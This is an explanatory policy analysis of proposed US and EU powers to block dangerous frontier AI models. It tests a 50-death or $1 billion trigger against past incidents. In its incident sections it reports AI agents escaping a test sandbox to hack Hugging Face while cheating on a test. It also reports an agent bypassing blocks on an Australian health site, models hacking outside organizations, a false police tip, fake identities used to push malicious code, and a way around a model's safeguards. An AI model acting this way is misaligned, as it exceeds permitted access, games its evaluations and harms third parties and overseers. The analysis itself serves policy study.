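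The FRONTIER Act covers more causes than the draft reportedly does, including chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. It excludes information already available in a similar form from a source other than another foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer could therefore not rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. It might still argue that the weapons clause does not apply, because that clause covers only assistance that is not "publicly available".

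### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic probably worked from the FRONTIER Act or its predecessor. The draft has almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent one, and the same court. If Anthropic did work from either bill, the word "imminent" more likely came from there than from workplace safety law, and Anthropic's most important change was to require a judge's approval before an order took effect.

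That change addresses a weakness in the FRONTIER Act, under which courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore block a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. The ban on Anthropic's models in June lasted only 18 days.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. That exception may not help a company that accepted the law but said an official had used it in retaliation. The bill would also limit the damage by requiring the secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and by barring a second provisional order on the same facts.

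The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft may still allow this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could not avoid the new procedure by calling its order an export control, unless it gave a different reason for the order. Agencies could still use their existing powers against smaller dangers, such as a threat to 30 people.

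### Two standards in one bill

The FRONTIER Act has a second standard that contains no casualty figure of its own. Licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking both probability and size into account. The standard would apply only to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

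That is close to an ordinary cost-benefit test, although it weighs only risks above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Failing it would not be enough for an emergency order. The evaluator would have to send the case to the secretary only if the failure also posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In principle, a model expected to do more harm than good could stay on the market because the danger was not yet present or impending.

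Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, review them every year and regulate the evaluators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs independent evaluation, praised the bill in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and it does not extend to the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm threshold would therefore be fixed, as it is in Anthropic's draft.

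### The bills of November and December

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the original FRONTIER Act in July, which would have displaced state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

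The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan may have kept the July figures, but Hashim and colleagues do not mention a harm threshold for any of the bills. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Officials would not need to prove imminent danger or any particular number of likely deaths, because the model would stay off the market until they approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

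The bill relies on outside organizations for testing. Schiff had favored closer scrutiny in September, when he called putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators there to test models before a company released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so the act is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

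In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a separate emergency power that would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The hospital attack in Case A would surely meet that standard, although neither Anthropic's draft nor the July FRONTIER Act covers the attack.

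The requirement that a danger be "immediate" could still be hard to meet. The secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, a model that might help someone build a weapon in eight months could be too dangerous under the planned safety standards without posing an immediate enough danger for an emergency order.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people involved in developing them. It would not need a forecast of casualties to do so. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, the risk that Anthropic named in June but left out of its October trigger.

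All these proposals have little time to pass, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including the model's code and weights. A developer that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

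The program would estimate the likelihood of events such as a loss of control or a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon. The bill has no casualty or damage threshold and does not expressly let the department reject a model that tests badly. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model after alarming results, while one that refused to cooperate could not release even a harmless model. The bill is therefore stricter than Anthropic's draft on access to models but weaker on blocking their release.

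A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for that vote, for Kennedy's bill or for Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence.

A House bill also uses the "kill switch" label. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) ties these orders to a "covered incident". It lists responses milder than a shutdown, such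 as switching to a backup or an earlier version, and notes that a response could itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The most influential senators working on the subject had not published a text by mid-September. Gold reported on 10 September that a bill might arrive as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized its likely terms from a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

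The bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could then challenge the decision in federal court. As in the FRONTIER Act, court review would come after officials acted, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would come before.

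Stan reports no casualty figure. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a scope that might exclude the cyberattacks that Anthropic's trigger covers. The bill would also override state AI laws, unlike the December proposals.

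These terms were still under negotiation. Later in September, Nix (2026) wrote in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do. Hashim and colleagues did not include the senators' bill among the three they counted as serious options in December. They expect Democrats to control Congress from January. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, would then presumably lose the posts from which they led the talks.

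### One death under the EU AI Act

In EU law, one death is enough to make an event a "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
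- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's serious-incident rules apply after an incident has happened and mainly require a report, so it is easy to overstate their contrast with the 50-death trigger. One death does not automatically let officials withdraw a model. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models allows 10 days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

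The EU's rule is therefore better compared with American incident-reporting rules, though it still covers more. Under it, a provider would probably have to report a single death that its model helped a user cause, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require reports of such misuse below the 50-person threshold.

### Systemic risk and the power to recall

The Commission's power to act against a model depends partly on "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products and services that use the model.

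The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the same threshold as in Anthropic's draft. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations, and neither route requires a forecast of deaths.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no separate harm test for a recall, but the Commission can ask for safety measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A provider facing a recall would probably argue that this harsher remedy needs at least as much evidence.

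The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one of these measures, even though the article calls them requests. Except in urgent cases, the provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. The Commission does not need a judge's permission to act, but the provider can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

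A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic could plausibly count as a systemic risk, since EU law does not require the risk to be imminent. The 40 hospital deaths in Case A are less certain to qualify because, although they are serious and foreseeable, a provider could argue that an attack on one hospital would not spread at scale. The EU standard is broader than Anthropic's trigger but does not cover every smaller disaster.

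The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through recalls and fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it could do little about one that an American company used only in its own laboratory. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would cover such a model.

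### A number, a standard or prior approval

These measures use three designs, and some combine them. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act have a numeric trigger. The EU's recall power and the SAFE AI Act's emergency power use a qualitative standard, which describes the danger in words. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release.

A numerical threshold shows developers most clearly which harms are large enough to justify a shutdown. If no plausible accident with a model could hurt more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, its developer can be fairly confident that the government will not shut it down. But the threshold does not specify how likely or how near the harm must be, so the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could lead to opposite decisions about the same model despite using the same figures.

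Even with a numeric trigger, the commerce secretary could issue a FRONTIER Act order within hours, though someone would first have to estimate the casualties. If an official invented a danger to punish a company, a judge could check the claim against the number, but this would protect the company less if the review came only after 45 days.

A qualitative standard avoids the odd result in Case A. It could also cover dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a faulty model in a chemical plant. Officials could act quickly because they would not have to show that more than 50 people would die. Developers would be less sure where the line was, especially in the first few years, before decisions and court rulings had settled what the words meant. A hostile official could also describe many ordinary risks as "serious". Written reasons, a prompt hearing and early access to a court would matter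 more than under a numeric standard.

If experts disagree widely about a model's risk, a company could release it under a trigger because the government had not proved its case, while a prior approval system would keep it off the market. This difference matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since an order after release would come too late.

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to CSIS. If the regulator publishes the tests a model must pass, a company can predict whether its model will be approved, but it may still not know when. Waiting for approval would also delay useful models, including some that could help defend against attacks.

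An approval system leaves officials the most room to abuse their power unnoticed. To stop a model under a trigger, an official must claim that something is wrong with it and defend the claim. Under an approval system, the official can stop it by leaving an application unanswered. Congress could set a deadline, but it would then have to decide whether a model became legal if the agency missed it. If it did, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through, and if it stayed illegal, the deadline would do little for the company.

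Approval alone also cannot deal with a danger discovered after release. The SAFE AI Act deals with such dangers by combining testing before release with emergency orders afterwards. A bill with a similar combination could keep the 50-person threshold for emergency orders and apply a broader standard before release, when a delay does not take a product away from people already using it.

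## Which real events would have met the trigger

None of the AI incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026 clearly met the trigger, mainly because they did too little harm. Several older cyberattacks cost more than $1 billion, but officials could not have shown beforehand that the harm was imminent. None of those attacks is known to have involved AI agents. No court or agency has applied the trigger to any event, so these judgments are analysis of public facts rather than legal rulings.

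Bot Mutiny cites Politico's observation that none of the incidents reported over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Some may still have met the trigger, because an incident that hurt nobody could reveal a large enough risk.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case began on 9 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. The models escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said the models had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and were trying to cheat.

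*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts about 17,600 recorded actions by the agents over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. It then rebuilt the affected machines, changed its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

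The breach easily meets the condition on causes, since it was a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's controls, but the harm was far below the bill's thresholds. Nobody was hurt, and neither company appears to have published a cost. Even a hypothetical response cost of $10 million would be only 1% of the damage threshold.

The incident could have done more harm than it did. Many companies download models and code from Hugging Face, so an agent that tampered with a popular file could have damaged systems elsewhere. Dubach notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorized software change that had reached users, but that this does not prove the agents were unable to make one. A government lawyer could build a case on that possibility, but would still have to explain how agents looking for test answers would cause $1 billion of damage. Nothing published so far explains this.

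A lawsuit California filed in November offers some evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley had already called the company's conduct "reckless" in a letter with 16 questions about the attack (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). If California proves its allegations, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a breakout, though foreseeing that an agent will break into something is different from foreseeing a catastrophe.

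The danger was clearly present while the agents were active. Hugging Face had stopped them by 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The Commerce Department would then have had to show that another breakout was close, and OpenAI could have answered that it was tightening the security of its test environment.

### The Australian portal and the other incidents

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was looking for information, kept meeting blocks and found a way around them (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file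 names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The harm in this case was even further below the trigger than in the Hugging Face breach. The case also shows that officials may have little chance to prove that a threat is imminent. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Officials cannot ask a judge to stop a danger that only the developer could know about, and here even OpenAI did not know for the first several weeks.

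Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press chronology that runs to 10 October, lists many more incidents, with outcomes but no dollar losses:

- Models from Anthropic and Google each hacked three outside organizations during security tests, and a Meta model hacked one.
- Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office.
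- Agents of uncertain origin made crude, unsuccessful attempts on Canada's national library and archives.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked it as spam.

CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that in August a model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, discussed a trivial case in which an AI assistant tampered with a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list.

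The successful hacks involved one of the three listed causes, but there is no public evidence that any of them threatened 51 people or $1 billion of property. The government also could not add their harms together to meet the trigger, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

The public record is incomplete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that quotes Axios, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered one batch of disclosures. In October, OpenAI added four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of its new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

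Companies may not report every incident, even where reporting is mandatory. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. A larger incident could therefore still come to light, although deaths or a billion-dollar loss would be hard to hide for long.

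OpenAI stopped work over much less than the trigger requires. On 26 September it paused training of its most advanced models, for the second time since July by Parekh's count. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. On the public evidence, the Commerce Department could not have obtained a blocking order on either date. These decisions suggest that OpenAI saw good reasons to stop a model well before 51 people were in danger, though a company can reasonably set a lower threshold for itself than the law sets for the government.

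### The model that the government did stop

The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest real test of a blocking power. It followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The concern was cyberattacks, which are among the causes listed in the bill. A model that helped criminals attack a large company could conceivably contribute to $1 billion of damage.

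The government disclosed no specific threat, so the public evidence would not have met the imminence requirement. Anthropic's main defense was that other available models could do the same tasks. This would also have made it harder to show that Fable 5 would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, since blocking one model would prevent little if attackers could switch to another. Officials may have had secret evidence that could change this conclusion.

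### Cyberattacks that cost more than $1 billion

Cyberattacks have caused losses above $1 billion several times without any known help from an AI agent. If a frontier model had materially helped the attackers in the cases below, how much of each loss counted toward the $1 billion trigger would depend largely on whether a judge treated lost business as property damage.

**NotPetya** was a destructive program that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a rough White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The six largest corporate losses it lists, led by $870 million at the drug company Merck, add up to about $2.3 billion.

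Even so, NotPetya probably passes the damage threshold. It permanently scrambled data on the computers it reached, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. If a judge counted corrupted data as damaged property, those losses would need to be only a tenth of the White House's $10 billion figure to reach $1 billion.

**Change Healthcare**, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, shut down its systems after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. Business disruption accounted for $867 million of that, and the rest was the direct cost of responding. This is the firmest of the three estimates because it comes from UnitedHealth's accounts, but it excludes losses at hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. Little of the known cost looks like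 property damage, unless a judge included the cost of restoring systems.

In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported that the attack also directly affected patient care, for example by delaying approval for treatment. Nobody has published a reliable count of deaths or serious injuries, so there is no way to tell whether the attack caused more than 50.

**Jaguar Land Rover**, the British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after one of the most expensive cyberattacks in British history, which began at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the cost of cyberattacks, estimated the loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The whole range is above $1 billion. But most of the loss came from lost production at the company and its suppliers,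 and the estimate assumed that the attack did no significant damage to factory equipment. If only property damage counted, the attack might fall far below the threshold.

The center has also had to decide whether separate attacks count as a single incident. Earlier in 2025, hackers attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op within a few days of each other. The center classed the attacks as one event, partly because one group claimed both and used similar methods, and estimated the combined loss at £270 million to £440 million. A judge could use the same reasoning to combine a gang's attacks, although the total in this case would still be less than $1 billion.

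In all three of the larger attacks, officials would have found it much harder to prove that the harm was imminent than that it would be large enough. The criminals entered Change Healthcare's network nine days before they locked its systems, according to congressional testimony by UnitedHealth's chief executive. The harm was imminent throughout those nine days, but the company did not know the attackers were there. NotPetya spread within hours, and blocking a model used to help write it would not have stopped it once it was spreading.

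Officials would have a better chance against a gang that had already struck and was still using the same model. They could cite the earlier attacks as evidence that more were coming, even without knowing the next victim. Whether that would be enough would depend on how much detail the judge required about the time and target.

### Two biological attacks

Neither of the two best-known biological attacks in the United States would have reached the casualty figure, though it can look low beside the pandemics that worry AI safety researchers. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill. Forty-five went to the hospital, and nobody died. If "serious injury" meant an illness that needed hospital care, the total would be six short of the 51 required. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people, five of whom died.

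Because the trigger concerns risk, these totals would not necessarily defeat the government's case. The anthrax could have infected many more people if more of it had spread through mail-sorting centers. Once investigators knew that someone was mailing anthrax, they could have argued that more letters were imminent. If a model had been helping the sender, the government would have had an arguable case for blocking the model in October 2001, but little case before the first letters arrived.

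### Chatbot deaths and software accidents

Lawsuits allege that AI chatbots contributed to deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Other families have made similar claims. By October 2026, Tech Policy Press had reported more than a dozen private suits against the company, as well as suits by several state attorneys general.

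The trigger could not cover these deaths even if the plaintiffs proved every allegation. Nobody used a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack, and a chatbot that gives a harmful answer in an ordinary conversation has not evaded its developer's controls in the usual sense. The deaths also happened separately, so they would not arise from a single incident. Lowering the threshold to one death would remove the need to count them together, but they still would not have a qualifying cause.

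Foreseeability would be much less of an obstacle. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, and some may have found it helpful. But a company that knows so many vulnerable people use its product can foresee that bad answers might do serious harm.

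Lawsuits, design changes and product safety rules are probably the best remedies for such cases, since a judge who blocked a whole model would also take it away from hundreds of millions of other people. Leaving these cases out is therefore easier to defend than leaving out large accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. If an AI model had written and released the update while following its developer's instructions, the trigger would not have applied, because the crash was an accident, not an attack.

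### Dangerous capabilities before any harm

Governments can also learn that a model is dangerous by testing it. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounted in its guidance of 30 April that the model was the first to combine individual hacking tasks into a complete intrusion without help, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. The test network was small and weakly defended.

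By December, models could do much more. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which would hardly deter a criminal. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, never succeeded.

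The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. The institute said it supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

This finding satisfies most of the trigger's conditions better than any of the 2026 incidents does. The cause is on the trigger's list, and the harm is foreseeable because a government institute has published the evidence. The harm is also arguably large enough, since attacks on companies have cost billions of dollars, though perhaps not in property damage. It is unclear whether a capability can be an "imminent" risk when nobody knows of a planned attack.

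A developer would have a good argument that a dangerous capability alone does not meet the "imminent" requirement. Judges usually try to give every word in a law some effect. If a dangerous capability were enough, "imminent" would add almost nothing to "foreseeable and material", and the government could seek to block every model with strong hacking capabilities at any time. A developer whose model was already on sale could add that weeks had passed without a catastrophe.

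The government could answer that the draft requires evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk". Evaluators study models and safeguards, and would rarely know what a particular criminal was planning. If a risk were imminent only when a plot was known, they would almost never have anything to report. The draft makes more sense if an assessment alone can reveal an imminent risk.

Cimino's account of Anthropic's intentions supports the government's reading. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduced, Cimino wrote that a court should be able to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", and that the bar should not be so high that officials never use the power when they need it. He did not mention a known attacker or a date. But the institute's December finding would meet only the first of his two conditions, because the institute did not test whether the safeguards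 were sufficient.

A capability alone is therefore probably not an imminent risk. It might become one if the public had access to the model and there was proof that criminals could get around its safeguards, especially if the developer refused to fix them. The government's case would be even stronger if the developer was about to publish the model's weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.

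### The cases compared

The judgment on each element in the table rests on evidence that was public or that officials could plausibly have had in time to act. Events that did not involve AI are treated as if a frontier model had materially contributed. Corrupted data counts as damaged property, but whether lost sales count is arguable. The table omits the separate condition that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, which would make every case harder to win.

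| Event | Size | Listed cause | Foreseeable | Imminent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Not met | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Not met |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Not met | Met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
| Hacks during tests by Anthropic, Google and Meta, 2026 | Not met | Met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | Not met | Arguable | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
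| Way around Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | Arguable | Met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Arguable | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Arguable | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Anthrax letters, after the first cases, 2001 | Arguable | Met | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Arguable | Not met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
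| Deaths alleged in chatbot lawsuits | Not met | Not met | Arguable | Arguable | Not met |
| UK finding on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Arguable | Met | Met | Arguable | Arguable |

The imminence requirement excludes more of these cases than the death and dollar thresholds do. Eight of the 12 cases fail on imminence, and five fail on size. Imminence is the only element that clearly fails in four cases, while size is the only one that clearly fails in the Hugging Face breach.

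These counts depend on which events are in the table. Three of the cyberattacks were included because they were unusually expensive, and a list of every AI incident in 2026 would consist almost entirely of events far too small to meet the trigger. The death and damage thresholds alone rule out a blocking order for the typical incident, and few people would want one for something as minor as a spam report to the police.

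If Congress cut both figures by 90%, to five people and $100 million, none of the ten cases marked "not met" would clearly become winnable for the government. The small incidents would still fall below the lower figures on the public evidence, and the large attacks would still fail the imminence requirement. If Congress instead deleted "imminent" and kept the figures, the government would only need to show a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to such an attack. It would have at least an arguable case against models like those imagined for NotPetya, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover, and perhaps against Fable 5.

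Attackers hide their plans, so a test of the model's capabilities would usually be the government's only warning. Whether the government could use the trigger before a catastrophe would depend mostly on whether a judge accepted the test results as proof of an imminent risk.

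## How a court would decide whether to block a model

Under the draft bill, an alarming test result could not stop a model by itself. The Commerce Department would have to take the developer to court and win. The reported procedure has four steps:

1. **Evaluation.** An independent evaluator that has registered with Commerce assesses the developer and its models. Rijo, who examined the 37-page text, writes that this would happen every 180 days.
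2. **Report.** An evaluator that finds an imminent enumerated risk has 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce.
3. **Petition.** Commerce asks the federal District Court for the District of Columbia for a blocking order. According to Hashim, it must make a detailed case of its own, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
4. **Ruling.** A judge grants or refuses the order. A first order would last 45 days.

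Some of these details could change, because Rijo found time limits and penalty amounts that were still blank or in brackets.

The 72 hours begin when the evaluator finishes its assessment, which may be long after it finds a danger. If an assessment takes 30 days and the evaluator discovers on day 3 that the model can design a deadly virus, the report would not be due until day 33. A responsible evaluator would probably tell Commerce sooner, but the reported deadline would not require it.

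A six-month cycle also leaves long gaps between evaluations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over five days in July, and an evaluator on that schedule could easily have missed the whole attack. Commerce might still learn of such an attack from the developer's incident report or from a whistleblower.

It is unclear whether Commerce could go to court on that kind of evidence alone. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino described a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". If the assessment is required, Commerce might be unable to petition over a danger the evaluator missed. The rule that Commerce must make its own case suggests the assessment is only evidence. Even then, officials would need facts from inside the company, and Mowshowitz thinks the evaluator would probably be their only source.

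### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Evaluators could certify themselves, which is why Bullock expects them to compete by offering undemanding audits at the lowest possible price.

The draft bans payments to evaluators that depend on the result, so a developer could not pay a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different evaluator next time. With an assessment due about twice a year, an evaluator that reported an imminent risk could lose the client within months, and other developers might avoid it too.

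Anthropic called this problem "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and exploring a licensing system, which the October draft left out.

A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that such safeguards matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists, who published their results in 2013, assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and checked their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed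 several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but two of the changes closely resemble Anthropic's June suggestions.

AI evaluation is a small field, and many people in it chose the work because they worry about AI, so the first evaluators might be strict even without licensing. Bullock's concern would become more serious as new firms entered the market to win business from developers.

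A lenient evaluator could also weaken a case that Commerce brought on other evidence, because the developer could show the judge the evaluator's recent report that found no imminent risk.

### "Without deference"

Hashim reports that the judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would therefore have to make their own prediction about the model. In many disputes with federal agencies, by contrast, a judge asks only whether officials reached a reasonable conclusion. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

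If government scientists think criminals are about to get around a model's safeguards, and equally qualified company scientists think the safeguards will hold, a judge reviewing a Commerce order for reasonableness would probably uphold it. But if the judge had to decide the question afresh and found both sides equally convincing, the judge would have to refuse the order, because the party that brings a civil case normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

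This rule is less unusual than critics suggest. An agency that asks a court for an injunction is a plaintiff, and the judge normally decides the facts. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to let the National Labor Relations Board obtain preliminary injunctions on easier terms than other plaintiffs. Most of the added difficulty for Commerce would therefore come from having to sue before it could act. The words "without deference" would mainly stop it from asking the court for special treatment.

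The rule would sometimes help the government, because a judge would not have to defer to a lenient evaluator either. A clean report therefore could not settle the case in the developer's favor.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the judge found no credible threat behind the supply chain designation, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The judge rejected the Pentagon's account under existing law, so courts can already reject a false security claim without a special rule against deference. A judge required to accept that account might have ruled the other way.

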